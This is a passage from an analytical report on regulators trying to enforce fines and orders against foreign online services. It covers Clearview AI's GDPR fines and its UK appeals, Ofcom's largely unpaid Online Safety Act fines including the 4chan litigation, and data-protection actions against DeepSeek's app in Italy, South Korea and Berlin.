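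Greek officials did not expect Clearview to pay. Two sources told Solomon that the authority had considered a formal reprimand but chose the largest fine available to show how seriously it took the breach. One official called this "the strategy of name and shame". This works best on a company whose customers care what a European regulator thinks, but Clearview's best-known customers are American law enforcement agencies, including Immigration and Customs Enforcement. Austria's authority imposed no fine and, as far as outsiders can tell, got much the same result as the authorities that did.

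### Clearview's defence

Clearview maintains that the GDPR does not apply to it. After the Dutch fine, Mulcaire said the company had no place of business or customers in the EU and did nothing there that would bring it under the law. This is a defence under the GDPR's test about offering goods or services, but the regulators relied on its test about monitoring people's behaviour. According to Privacy Company, the Dutch authority found Dutch people in the database and reasoned that a constantly growing collection of captioned photographs lets someone follow a person's life over time.

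The company also says it could not obey a deletion order. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said deleting French residents' data is impossible because nobody can tell from a public photograph whether a person is a French citizen. Citizenship is the wrong test, because the GDPR protects people according to where they are, but most photographs do not reveal the person's location either.

Clearview has used this defence unevenly. It ignored the proceedings in Greece and France but fought the British decision through three levels of court. It has also been litigating in Canada, according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*. The British case is therefore the fullest test of whether European data protection law applies to a company like Clearview.

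### The British case

The UK's data protection authority, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), issued its fine and its order in May 2022. Clearview appealed the next month to the First-tier Tribunal, which hears appeals against regulators' decisions. The tribunal first considered whether the ICO had jurisdiction over the company.

That depended on whether Clearview's work counted as monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK, or was at least "related to" such monitoring, and on whether the GDPR excluded the work because Clearview did it for foreign governments. The GDPR does not apply to activities "outside the scope of Union law". Both the EU and UK versions of the regulation mattered because Clearview's conduct spanned Brexit.

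In October 2023, almost a year after the hearing, the First-tier Tribunal ruled for Clearview. It found that police forces using the service were monitoring people and that Clearview's processing was related to their monitoring. But all the clients did law enforcement or national security work for foreign states, so the tribunal concluded that the exclusion covered Clearview too. Clearview had relied mainly on a different argument, that it was outside the law's territorial reach.

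The ICO appealed, and in October 2025 three judges of the Upper Tribunal reversed the decision. They read the exclusion as covering only the powers that EU member states have kept for themselves. Both sides accepted that foreign states are immune from the GDPR under international law, but the judges knew of no authority that extended this immunity to a private company selling services to a state as an independent business.

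Clearview's barrister, Anya Proops, argued that a client's upload and Clearview's search were "two sides of the same coin", so regulating the company meant indirectly regulating foreign police. Clearview did not claim to be its clients' agent. The judges saw the upload and the search as separate steps taken by separate parties, as in any other exchange of data.

The judges went further than the First-tier Tribunal on monitoring. The First-tier Tribunal had thought that sorting faces by mathematical similarity revealed nothing about behaviour, but Clearview stores much more than the vectors used for this sorting. The evidence included the company's material on one man, with pictures of him smoking, performing music, holding a lot of dollar bills and carrying a handgun, as well as police mugshots. Clearview had gathered and sorted this material, ready for any client who might search for him.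 The judges compared this to a hotel camera, which monitors the people in the lobby even if nobody watches the recording.

They also agreed with the lower tribunal that a company's processing can be related to monitoring that somebody else does. Clearview objected that it could not know how its clients used their search results. But its own "Lunch and Learn" marketing material promoted the service as a tool for investigating people as well as identifying them.

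Proops's futility argument is the most relevant to small foreign actors. British courts presume that Parliament does not intend to command foreigners abroad, partly because it could not make them obey. In 2021 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it ruled that KBR, an American company, did not have to give the Serious Fraud Office documents held overseas. Proops asked the judges to read the GDPR's reach as narrowly as its words allowed. They refused because the statute in KBR's case did not expressly cover companies abroad, whereas the GDPR does. When legislators have clearly said that a law applies abroad, a regulator's inability to collect a fine is therefore no reason to read it narrowly.

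Proops also argued that it would be disproportionate to apply the whole GDPR to a company over a trivial amount of activity involving the UK. The judges found no minimum threshold in the monitoring test and held that proportionality matters only later, when a tribunal examines the fine and the order. On this reading, a one-person business that monitors a few people in Britain is covered, though it could argue for a smaller fine.

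Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case in support of the ICO, had submitted the Greek, Austrian and Dutch decisions against Clearview, which reached conclusions similar to the ICO's. The judges did not rely on these decisions because it was not their role to hear new factual evidence.

The law firm Slaughter and May suggested that other scraping of British or European personal data to train AI, by developers abroad, may now count as monitoring. That is possible but doesn't follow automatically, because the judges stressed that Clearview arranged its data by person so that clients could look people up and build a picture of them. A developer that scrapes photographs to train an image generator, and keeps no searchable record of individuals, could reasonably argue that its purpose is different.

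The ICO won on three of its four grounds. The fourth concerned a trial of the service by British clients, which the ICO had not pursued in its submissions to the First-tier Tribunal. The Upper Tribunal sent the case back to the First-tier Tribunal to consider the fine and the order themselves. Clearview then got permission to appeal to the Court of Appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

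The Court of Appeal heard the case on 19–21 October 2026. Rijo (2026), in *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*, describes the three grounds using Privacy International's written argument, so the account comes from Clearview's opponents:

- Clearview does not itself monitor anyone's behaviour.
- Its processing is not related to monitoring by its clients.
- Even if it is related, the law excludes it because the clients are foreign states.

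To win, Clearview has to succeed on the first ground and on one of the other two. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports that the company also argued that an order to delete data could end its business. That fear is surprising, since the regulator cannot enforce its orders in New York. Perhaps a binding British judgment would matter to investors or future customers, or Clearview hopes to sell in Britain again.

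The Court of Appeal had not published a judgment by early December 2026. If the ICO wins, the First-tier Tribunal will have to decide whether Clearview broke the law. No British court has yet considered that question, more than four years after the fine.

### Delivering the papers

Greece and Italy have struggled to give Clearview formal notice of their decisions. The Greek authority sent its decision through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York. A consular document from September 2024, more than two years after the fine, records that delivery was impossible because "no representative showed up to receive it". Italy also tried to serve notice through its New York consulate and got no reply. According to Solomon, the Italian state's lawyers then recommended hiring an American law firm.

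Italy's authority, the Garante, also turned to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI* reports that Garante commissioner Guido Scorza said in April 2025 that he was working with the FTC to notify Clearview officially. He suggested that an American judge could then order the company to cooperate.

Proper notice would remove one of Clearview's objections, but Scorza's hope of a court order looks optimistic. The €20 million fine would still be a penalty, which makes it hard to enforce. The order to delete Italians' data has a slightly better chance because it is not a demand for money, but Clearview copies public web pages and would probably raise a free speech defence. When Scorza spoke, Clearview had not paid the fine and still had the data on its servers.

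The CNIL has reportedly approached the FTC as well. Solomon reports no result and doubts that the current American administration, which is protective of its technology companies, will want to help. Several American government agencies are also Clearview customers.

### Directors and prosecutors

When the Dutch authority announced its fine in September 2024, it also said it might penalise Clearview's directors personally. It confirmed to Solomon in 2025 that it was investigating this, but declined interviews. It also refused to release its communications with the company, saying even the file names would reveal too much. It has urged Dutch lawmakers to consider criminal penalties for such cases. The investigation had produced no public result by April 2025.

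An individual is easier to reach than a company because individuals travel. Privacy Company points to the founder of the messaging service Telegram, whom French police arrested in 2024, and asks whether pursuing Clearview's managers would work better than fining the firm. But French police could arrest him because he had landed in France and they were acting in a criminal investigation. A fine on a director who lives in New York would be no easier to collect than one on the company, unless the director owned assets in Europe.

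Criminal charges would give authorities more enforcement options. Article 84 of the GDPR lets member states add their own penalties, and Austria has made some misuse of personal data a crime. In October 2025 noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed a criminal complaint in Austria against Clearview and its managers. The complaint does not oblige prosecutors to charge anyone.

If prosecutors pursued Clearview's executives, they could use the EU-US agreement on legal assistance in criminal matters or seek a warrant that police elsewhere in the EU would carry out. Extradition from the United States is much less likely, since it generally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries, and Clearview operates openly in the United States. Executives would more realistically have to stay out of Europe, which would be inconvenient if they wanted to sell to European governments but may not matter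 much if the company has given up on those customers.

### What the decisions changed

There is little sign that Clearview has changed how it treats Europeans' data. A Solomon reporter asked the company whether it held their data and got no answer. Clearview did tell the data protection authority in Hamburg that it had deleted certain data, so it can evidently remove some records. The Upper Tribunal judgment also describes a way for people in the UK to ask the company to stop using their pictures, but in the past tense, so the option may no longer exist.

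Clearview responded quite differently to an American case. After a settlement in Illinois on 4 May 2022, two weeks before the ICO's fine, it blocked searches of photographs located in that state. It also stopped creating vectors from images with Illinois metadata, from servers with Illinois addresses and from websites with words such as "Chicago" in their addresses. It could presumably apply the same filters to France or Greece. They would catch only some of the pictures, since the company estimated in 2022 that only about 2% of its images carried location data. But the Illinois measures make it hard to accept that the company can do nothing.

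American privacy claims have put pressure on Clearview that European fines have not. The company negotiated a settlement with people across the United States who said it had misused their photographs. In July 2026 a federal appeals court threw out the settlement, partly because nobody representing the nationwide group had agreed to its "meager" benefits, according to Law360's *7th Circ. Nixes Clearview AI Privacy Deal Over Class Rift*. Clearview has to take part in these cases because an American judgment can lead to the seizure of its assets.

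The strongest argument for the European decisions is that they have kept European police from using the service. Clearview says it has no customers in the EU, and the First-tier Tribunal accepted unchallenged evidence that it served only agencies outside the UK and the EU. According to Solomon, people in the EU can apparently reach the tool only by disguising their location. A European police force would find it hard to justify buying searches from a company whose service the national regulator has declared unlawful.

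The timing suggests that the fines do not fully explain Clearview's departure from Europe. British clients ran 721 searches during a trial that began in June 2019 and ended in March 2020, almost two years before Italy imposed the first of the fines. *The New York Times* exposed the company's methods in 2020, and the publicity and the investigations that followed may have contributed more to its departure. Biometric Update notes that Clearview never fully launched in Europe and has recently concentrated on contracts with the US federal government. The evidence that it has no European clients comes largely from the company itself, which has a legal interest in saying so because this is its main argument that the GDPR does not apply to it.

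That interest may help to keep Clearview away. A single contract with a European police force would weaken the defence it has used against every regulator, and might give the authorities a payment to seize. This is an inference from the company's position, since Clearview has not said it turns down European customers for this reason.

Warnings to potential customers are easier to enforce than measures against Clearview itself. In 2024 the Dutch authority's chair, Aleid Wolfsen, said that Clearview's breaches made it illegal to use its services, and the authority warned Dutch organisations that they risked large penalties. Dutch police forces and security firms have addresses and budgets in the Netherlands, so the authority can penalise them without help from abroad. But the authority cannot stop a police force in Brazil from searching for a Dutch face, and not every face-search service relies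 on selling to police. PimEyes, for example, is open to the public.

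## Ofcom's fines on small overseas websites

The Clearview fines all concern one company, but Ofcom, which enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, fined eleven providers of online services between March 2025 and October 2026. It has told Parliament how many of them paid. This is the best-documented example of a regulator pursuing small foreign services. The sample is small, and it is skewed because Ofcom fines only providers it believes have broken the rules.

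### From a request for documents to a fine

The Act requires a service to assess how likely its users are to come across illegal content, keep a written record of the assessment and reduce the risks. Its terms of service must explain how it protects users from such content. A site that carries pornography must also use "highly effective" age checks to keep children out.

Most of these duties apply to a forum run by volunteers as well as to Facebook. *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?* (Smith, 2026), a commentary by a lawyer critical of the Act, cites the government's estimate that the Act would cover 100,000 providers worldwide. About 25,000 of them are in the UK, and four-fifths of those have fewer than ten staff. If the other 75,000 are similar in size, most foreign providers with duties under the Act are tiny.

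Ofcom often starts a case with an information notice, a binding demand for documents or data. Ignoring the notice is a criminal offence as well as grounds for a fine. If Ofcom then has reasonable grounds to believe that the provider has broken a duty, it sends a provisional notice of contravention, and the provider can respond. Finally, Ofcom can issue a confirmation decision, which can require changes, impose a fine and add a daily penalty for delay. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

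Failing to answer an information request properly is the easiest breach to prove against a company abroad, because Ofcom only has to show that it asked and got no proper answer. The Dutch authority's case against Locatefamily.com was similarly easy to prove. Ofcom often adds this charge to a more serious one. In July 2026 it fined the operator of Fapello.com, a site for sharing pornographic images, £600,000 for having no age checks and £30,000 for failing to answer an information request on time (McGrady, 2026, *Ofcom Fines Operator of Fapello.com £630,000 for AV 'Failings'*).

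Pornography sites were an early priority. Ofcom's *Enforcement Programme to protect children from encountering pornographic content* (2025) began in January 2025 with sites that publish their own material. Ofcom has since pursued forums, sites where users upload pornography, and AI "undressing" services that produce nude pictures of real people.

### Who paid, who left and who carried on

The fullest count of the fines is in *Online Safety Act* (Griffiths, 2026), a letter that Ofcom's online safety director sent to a House of Lords committee on 6 October. By then, Ofcom had imposed 31 fines on 11 providers, worth more than £7 million in total. Two providers had paid fines totalling £135,000, less than 2% of the amount imposed.

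The two companies that paid their fines owed about £67,500 each on average, against more than £760,000 for each of the other nine. Perhaps a small fine is cheaper to pay than to fight. Ofcom may also fine cooperative companies less. Griffiths does not name the two or say where they are based, so they may not be foreign.

When a provider has no assets in the UK, Ofcom often needs help from foreign police forces and private specialists to find people and property to act against. According to Griffiths, some providers have deliberately incorporated in places where companies have to register little information. Even when Ofcom finds an owner, it needs a foreign court to recognise a British judgment. Ofcom says it has started trying to recover every overdue fine.

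Griffiths expects larger firms to pay more readily, and they probably will, since they tend to have British assets. Ofcom's early cases concentrated on smaller services that posed specific risks to UK users, and the vast majority of those are abroad. The low collection rate is therefore good evidence about small foreign actors, but weak evidence of how Ofcom would fare against a large platform.

Ofcom's chief executive, Melanie Dawes, reportedly told a House of Commons committee on 20 October that, of the nine providers that had not paid, four had geo-blocked the UK and three were running unchanged. This second-hand account, which Tsai quotes from Guido Fawkes, refers to eleven fines, whereas Griffiths counts 31 fines against eleven providers. Griffiths's version is more reliable because it comes from Ofcom in writing.

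Those figures leave two providers that had not paid, left or carried on as before. At least one of them probably changed its site. On 4 September 2026 Ofcom (2026) announced that it had fined a pornography provider £700,000 for not having age checks and £30,000 for ignoring an information request, and reported that the site had since introduced the checks. The provider cannot have paid by 6 October, because its fine was more than five times the total Ofcom had collected by then, though the deadline for paying may not have passed. On these figures, at least five of the eleven providers changed what people in Britain could see, and at least four of those five had not paid.

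That provider had age checks in place by the time Ofcom announced the fine, so the investigation, or fear of losing its British visitors, may have persuaded it instead. A site that makes money from those visitors has a reason to add age checks even if it never intends to pay the fine.

Ofcom treats a site that has geo-blocked the UK as no longer in breach. But the owner can easily lift the block, a weakness Griffiths raises with the Lords committee.

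Ofcom's chair, Ian Cheshire, told the Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee that the aim was "not just fines or keeping score, but genuinely changing behaviours" (transcript, *The work of Ofcom*, 2026). His example of success was X, formerly Twitter, a large company with much more to lose in Britain than the operator of an obscure forum.

4chan's lawyer, Preston Byrne, gives a figure that looks much better for Ofcom. He says it has sent orders to about 200 American platforms and that only four, all his clients, refused. He has no motive to flatter Ofcom, because he uses the figure to argue that American companies need more protection from foreign regulators. But he is better placed to know about his own clients than about the other 196 or so platforms. A platform that answers a letter may not have added age checks or removed anything, and some may have blocked the UK. The 200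 probably also include large companies with British offices.

Byrne's figure and Ofcom's can both be right, because Ofcom does not fine companies that cooperate. A regulator that persuaded 190 of 200 companies to comply could still collect few of its fines, because it would fine only the other ten. Neither figure covers the providers Ofcom never contacted, which must be nearly all of the estimated 100,000. Smith reports that supporters of the Act call its enforcement a paper tiger, while critics say it frightens small, low-risk forums. Both complaints may be justified, since a careful hobbyist might close a forum after reading the guidance while a site that Ofcom has fined several times stays open.

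### 4chan's case against Ofcom

4chan is a website where people post images and text, mostly anonymously. The company told the court that it had no presence, operations or infrastructure outside the United States, so it fits the description of a small foreign actor despite its large audience. Ofcom had grounds to apply the Act because 4chan had told advertisers that the site had more than 20 million visitors a month and that over 7% of its users were British, the largest share after the United States. That is about 1.4 million people, so it is hard to argue that 4chan has no significant number of UK users.

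On 14 April 2025, Ofcom sent 4chan an information notice asking for its written assessment of illegal content, according to the judge's account of the facts quoted in Reason's *4chan & Kiwi Farms Can't Sue U.K. Internet Regulator in American Court* (2026). Ofcom also asked for the company's worldwide revenue. 4chan says the notice warned that not complying could lead to arrest and up to two years in prison.

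4chan did not hand over the information. On 12 August Ofcom sent a provisional notice threatening a fine of £20,000 and a further £100 a day for up to 60 days. 4chan replied that the First Amendment protected it and that Ofcom had not served the papers properly. Ofcom confirmed the fine on 13 October, and the daily penalties later reached their £6,000 limit.

In March 2026, Ofcom imposed larger fines on 4chan, totalling £520,000. Curcio breaks this down as £450,000 for not having age checks, £50,000 over the assessment of illegal content and £20,000 over the terms of service. With the earlier penalties, 4chan owes £546,000, roughly 8% of all the fines Ofcom has imposed under the Act.

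4chan has made a show of not paying. Byrne answered the March decision with an AI-generated picture of a giant hamster and a reminder that Britain had lost the American Revolutionary War, as Reason (2026) reports. When Ofcom sent payment details in July, he replied with another hamster and said that 4chan had no UK assets and that Ofcom would have to go to an American court, according to Scottish Legal News' *And finally… spin your wheels*. Concern for reputation is supposed to make companies obey laws that regulators cannot enforce, but it may have the opposite effect here, because a site that trades on being controversial probably gains more from mocking a foreign regulator than from complying.

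#### The suit in Washington

4chan and Kiwi Farms sued Ofcom in the federal court in Washington on 27 August 2025, two weeks after the provisional notice. They asked the court to declare, in effect, that the Act was unenforceable against them, according to the law firm Covington (2025). According to Taylor Wessing (2025), another firm, they argued that Ofcom's demands violated the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches and the Fifth Amendment's privilege against self-incrimination. They also relied on Section 230, the American law that shields websites from liability for what their users post, and argued that notices sent by email were invalid.

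In December, Ofcom asked the court to dismiss the case under the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act, the American statute that protects foreign governments and their agencies from most civil suits. The forums relied on the statute's exception for commercial activity. Judge Rudolph Contreras rejected that argument on 15 September 2026, because demanding information and imposing fines is regulation, not something private businesses ordinarily do. He wrote that the forums wanted to use American courts "as a sword against Ofcom rather than as a shield". Ofcom therefore did not need to answer the forums' claims.

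The companies had also argued that it would be perverse to let Ofcom threaten Americans with fines and arrest while remaining immune from suit. The judge replied that Congress had made that choice and could change it. He took no view on whether Ofcom had violated anyone's rights, and pointed out that the companies could challenge its decisions in Britain.

The same reasoning should protect other foreign regulators. A data protection authority that fines an American company is exercising a government power, so the company would probably lose if it sued in an American court to stop the fine. An American website that receives a European penalty can ignore it, challenge it in Europe or wait for someone to try to collect it.

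#### What the judge said about collecting the fine

The judge's passing remarks covered more than his expectation that Ofcom would have to collect through an American court. They do not bind later judges, and Byrne notes that neither side had briefed one of the points.

The judge remarked that American courts generally refuse to enforce foreign judgments that violate the Constitution. He cited *Matusevitch v. Telnikoff*, a 1995 decision in which his court refused to enforce a British judgment because it conflicted with the First Amendment. He said this would apply to the forums if they were right about their constitutional claims, which he had not decided.

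Those claims are stronger against some of the fines than others. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton* (2025), the US Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check their visitors' ages. The comparison is imperfect because much of 4chan's content isn't pornography, but the £450,000 fine for lacking age checks no longer looks like an obvious breach of American free speech law. The fines over the illegal content assessment and the terms of service may be easier to challenge, because they concern how a site handles what its users write.

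The judge's other remark would apply even if 4chan were wrong about the Constitution. The judge wrote that if a British judgment were penal, the companies "may find a receptive audience" in American courts, which are "not necessarily required" to enforce such judgments. This is a cautious statement of the rule against enforcing foreign penal judgments. The rule would probably cover Ofcom's fines, because they go to the state and punish breaches of a public duty.

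Dawes told the committee in October that if foreign courts got in the way, Ofcom would at some point "have to accept that we won't be able to recover that money". Byrne treats this as a concession that the case is over, but the statement was conditional, and Ofcom has not yet put the question of recovery to an American court. Dawes did not, however, suggest a way round the problem.

Because the court dismissed the case on immunity grounds, it also left open whether notices sent by email are legally valid. Byrne had argued in The Blaze, an American conservative outlet, that a ruling against email would weaken the GDPR and the EU's Digital Services Act as well, because European regulators send notices that way too. If Ofcom ever tried to collect its fines, 4chan would raise the point again.

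Katten warns that people abroad who commit offences under the Act could also be arrested if they travel to the UK. That risk would matter only to small website owners who might visit, such as those with family or business there.

### Cutting a site off from its income and its users

The Act also lets Ofcom respond to a site that ignores it by asking a court for business disruption measures, which are orders against other companies that the site depends on. A service restriction order can require payment firms, advertising networks or search engines to stop serving the site. An access restriction order can require internet providers or app stores to prevent people in the UK from reaching it. The Act reserves access restriction orders for cases where cutting off the site's commercial services has not been enough, or would not be enough, to prevent significant harm.

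These orders bind firms that do business in Britain, so even Byrne accepts that the UK can use them. He describes blocking as Britain censoring its own people, which it has "the sovereign right" to do, and says that 4chan has already "priced that in". But the site sells advertising partly on the basis of its British audience, so an order would presumably cost it some revenue.

Griffiths's letter describes the obstacles to getting a court order but does not mention any order that has been granted. Ofcom had not blocked 4chan by 20 October, when Byrne wrote that it "may" try to. This is surprising because the main obstacle, that Ofcom can start the court process only if a site is still breaking its duties, does not seem to apply to 4chan, which has refused to change anything. Perhaps Ofcom is still preparing a case, or expects a judge to hesitate over blocking a whole forum that carries much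 lawful speech. The American government's dislike of British online safety rules may also make Ofcom careful, though Ofcom has not given that as a reason.

Ofcom has asked the Lords committee to consider several changes:

| Subject | The law now | What Ofcom suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Sites that have left | Ofcom can apply only while a breach continues | Allow orders against sites that have geo-blocked the UK or gone offline but could easily return |
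| Unpaid fines | Not paying is insufficient if the site now complies or has geo-blocked | Make non-payment a ground by itself |
| Interim orders | Ofcom must show that a breach is likely and that the harm is too serious to wait | Require only grounds to suspect a breach, with urgency and a risk of serious harm to the public interest |
| Copies of a site | The Act does not expressly provide for orders that extend to new copies | Confirm that an order can cover mirror sites without a return to court |
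| Urgent cases | Every measure goes through a court | Consider letting Ofcom itself order a provider to act temporarily |

The suggestion on unpaid fines would improve collection the most, but only from some of the providers. A site that has added age checks and wants to keep its British income would have a strong reason to pay if it risked losing access to British payment firms. An order would only ensure that a site that has already blocked the UK stayed away, since it has no British income to lose.

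The change could also backfire. A foreign site that adds age checks is currently safe from blocking, even if it never pays the fine for its earlier breach. Without that protection, some operators would have less reason to comply and might leave the British market instead, because a fine of several hundred thousand pounds could exceed what that market is worth to them. Few people would miss Fapello, but the same rule would apply to a discussion forum with useful content.

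Orders that cover mirror sites seem easier to justify, since a court would already have decided that the content they copy was unlawful or unprotected by age checks. The suggestion for urgent cases would add little against small foreign actors, because it would only let Ofcom instruct the provider, and providers like 4chan already ignore its instructions. It might be useful against a large platform that responds to Ofcom.

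Byrne objects most strongly to easier interim orders, which he describes as more or less unilateral powers to block foreign sites before a case has begun. That description goes too far, because under Ofcom's suggestion a judge would still decide, though on suspicion and before the site had had a chance to answer fully. Byrne is right that people can get round a block with a virtual private network (VPN), software that disguises a user's location. This limits what a block can achieve but does not make it useless, since children who come across a site by accident are unlikely to be using a VPN.

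Smith has a broader concern about giving Ofcom stronger enforcement powers. Under the European Convention on Human Rights, people must be able to foresee with reasonable certainty what the law requires of them, and this matters to users as well as platforms. When a court blocks a site, people who posted lawfully on it also lose their British audience. Smith doubts that amendments can repair the Act, whose design he considers defective, because its supporters picture large social networks while most of the services it covers are much smaller.

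### American shield bills

Members of Congress have proposed changing the rule that defeated 4chan. The GRANITE Act is before both the House and the Senate, and the HOMEFRONT Act is before the House. According to Byrne, whom Tsai quotes, either bill would remove sovereign immunity from foreign censors and let the Americans they target sue them in federal court. Each bill will lapse if it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027.

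The main argument for the bills is that the existing protection works only as a defence. A company can resist a British fine when Ofcom tries to collect it, but Ofcom may never try, and meanwhile the debt and the threat of arrest remain. A large company can tolerate this. The owner of a small forum may not know that an American court would probably refuse to help Ofcom, and may geo-block Britain or delete lawful posts to be safe. If Byrne's figure of four refusals among 200 platforms is roughly right, most recipients did not refuse. He would say that they gave way to an order they could have ignored. The four that refused also had lawyers who, by Byrne's account, worked for free.

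Supporters can also point to the judgment, in which Contreras wrote that Congress could allow such suits within constitutional limits. Congress has also protected Americans from foreign speech laws before. Since 2010, the SPEECH Act has stopped American courts from enforcing foreign libel judgments that fall short of First Amendment standards. That law mostly limits what a foreign judgment can do in the United States, while the new bills would go much further by allowing suits against the foreign regulator.

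The first argument against the bills is that they would add little. American courts already decline to collect foreign fines, and Congress could make that certain for online speech cases with a narrow statute like the one on libel. Removing Ofcom's immunity would mainly let Americans win judgments that they would have trouble collecting. Ofcom's office and staff are in Britain, where a court would be no more willing to enforce an American award against a British public body than an American court is to collect Ofcom's fines.

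Reciprocity is a more serious objection. American agencies also investigate and penalise foreign companies, so if Congress decided that a foreign regulator loses its immunity by writing to an American company, other countries could apply the same rule to the Federal Trade Commission or American financial regulators. The bills could also discourage cooperation that benefits Americans, such as joint work against fraud or child sexual abuse. Much would depend on how any final text defined censorship. A demand for age checks on a pornography site would be a borderline case, because Texas makes the same demand.

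Neither bill would give American websites a right to reach users in Britain. If Ofcom persuaded a British court to order UK internet providers to block 4chan, the providers would have to comply regardless of what Congress had enacted.

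## DeepSeek and the attempts to restrict its app

DeepSeek is a Chinese AI lab whose R1 model surprised the technology industry in January 2025, because the company said it could rival much larger American systems at a fraction of the cost. Its chatbot had been on the web since November 2023, and millions of people downloaded its phone app within days of the worldwide release on 15 January 2025. DeepSeek is not a tiny firm, but it told Italy's competition authority that it had no offices outside China (AGCM, 2025). European regulators therefore had no DeepSeek assets to seize, as was the case for Ofcom with 4chan.

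DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone can download them and run the model without the company's app or website.

Four authorities took action against the service between January 2025 and April 2026:

| Authority | Measure | Phone app | Website | What DeepSeek did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's data protection authority | Order to stop processing data of people in Italy | Gone from Italian stores before the order | Stayed open | Withdrew the app, denied that EU law applied |
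| South Korea's data protection authority | Suspension of new downloads | Off the stores for ten weeks | Stayed open | Appointed a local representative, revised its privacy policy, stopped one data transfer |
| Berlin's data protection authority | Request to DeepSeek, then notices to Apple and Google | Stayed in German stores | Not targeted | Refused |
| Italy's competition authority | Consumer protection case | Not targeted separately | Stayed open | Promised warnings and terms in Italian |

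### Italy's order to stop processing data

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025. It asked what personal data the company collected, on what legal basis, and whether it kept the data in China, according to the Garante's *IA* (2025). It also asked what DeepSeek had trained its models on and, if it had scraped the web, how it had informed the people concerned. QuotidianoPiù (2025), an Italian news site, reported that the company had 20 days to answer.

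DeepSeek replied within a day that it had not entered the Italian market and did not plan to, that it had removed its app from the Italian app stores, and that the GDPR did not apply to it. The Garante found the reply "entirely unsatisfactory" and on 30 January ordered DeepSeek to stop processing the data of people in Italy, effective as soon as the company received the order. It also opened an investigation but has apparently not announced the result.

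The Garante's order, *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), lists breaches by DeepSeek: it had no EU representative, its privacy policy was only in English and left out required information, and it stored users' data in China without the safeguards the GDPR requires. The Garante warned that disobeying it could lead to fines and criminal penalties.

DeepSeek's denial was weak but not absurd. The Garante applied the GDPR's test for offering services, which depends on the company's intention, and DeepSeek did no paid advertising in Italy. Its privacy policy was only in English, which the Garante counted as a breach, but this is also mild evidence that the company had not designed the service for Italians. However, DeepSeek had put its app in the Italian app stores. The Garante treated it as beyond doubt that the test was met and did not give the evidence it relied on.

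The Garante, Italy's data protection authority, announced in the headline of its press release *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025) that it had blocked DeepSeek. But it had addressed the order to two companies in China and required nothing of Italian internet providers. The app had already left the stores before the order, so the Garante's first letter, or the publicity around it, probably did more than the order. The website stayed open to registered users, and DeepSeek limited new registrations only because, it said, it was under cyberattack. On 10 December 2025, more than ten months after the order, officials from Italy's competition authority typed "how are you?" in Italian into the chatbot and got a reply.

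### South Korea's suspension of new downloads

South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) achieved more with a milder measure. The app was removed from South Korean app stores at 6 p.m. on 15 February 2025, according to Fortune (2025). DeepSeek had recently appointed a representative in the country, according to ThaiCERT's *South Korea Temporarily Suspends DeepSeek App Downloads Over Data Protection Concerns* (2025), so the regulator had a local contact.

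Reports differ on who decided to suspend downloads. ThaiCERT, a Thai cybersecurity agency, describes a suspension by the PIPC, while PBS reports that DeepSeek paused downloads and agreed to work with the regulator before relaunching. DeepSeek had acknowledged overlooking some Korean rules, so the pause was probably a joint arrangement that spared the PIPC from having to force a company in China to comply.

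The suspension applied only to new downloads. People who already had the app could keep using it, and anyone could use the website. The PIPC advised users not to type personal information into the chatbot, according to Asia Business Daily's *Temporarily Suspended from 6 p.m. on the 15th*. Several Korean ministries and the police went further and blocked DeepSeek on their own computers, which needed no cooperation from the company. Australia also blocked it on government devices.

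In late March the PIPC's chair, Ko Hak-su, told reporters that DeepSeek considered the Korean market important and had promised to try to comply with Korean law, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek intends to comply with domestic laws* (2025). In April the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent personal information to companies in China and the United States without users' consent, and had passed the text of users' prompts to a Chinese firm, Beijing Volcano Engine Technology. DeepSeek told the regulator it had done this to improve the service and had stopped sending prompts on 10 April, according to a Reuters report carried by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

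Downloads resumed on 28 April. By then DeepSeek had revised its privacy policy and published a Korean version, though it only partly accepted the PIPC's recommendations, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Users could now opt out of having their data sent to China and the United States, according to The Annapurna Express' *DeepSeek available to download again in South Korea after suspension*. An opt-out is weaker than asking for consent first, and DeepSeek's own statement is the only evidence that the prompts no longer go to Volcano Engine. These are still the most substantial privacy changes that any of the four authorities obtained.

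The pause came when the app was new and gaining users quickly, so DeepSeek presumably lost many Korean customers each week it was off the stores. The PIPC could also offer to let the app return after DeepSeek made a list of fixes. The Garante's order contained no comparable offer.

### Berlin's notices to Apple and Google

Each German state has its own data protection authority, and Berlin's led the case against DeepSeek. On 6 May 2025 it gave the company three options: remove its app from German app stores, stop sending users' data to China, or meet the GDPR's conditions for sending it there. DeepSeek did none of these.

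The Berlin case concerned only the transfers. China has no EU adequacy decision, so DeepSeek needed other safeguards to send personal data there. The commissioner, Meike Kamp, concluded that DeepSeek had not provided convincing evidence of such safeguards. Chinese authorities have wide access to data that Chinese companies hold, and users have no effective way to challenge this. The office also gave better reasons than the Garante for applying the GDPR, noting that the app worked in German and had a German description in the app stores.

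On 27 June the Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) announced that she had used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, to report the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. The notices went to the two companies' Irish subsidiaries, which have assets and staff in the EU.

Anybody can file an Article 16 notice, and the platform has to examine it and decide, but it doesn't have to agree. Under the DSA, a platform that ignores a notice risks losing its protection against liability for what others put on its service only if a careful platform could have recognised the illegality from the notice "without a detailed legal examination". A notice about a counterfeit handbag might meet that standard, but lawyers need months to assess whether DeepSeek's safeguards for data in China are good enough.

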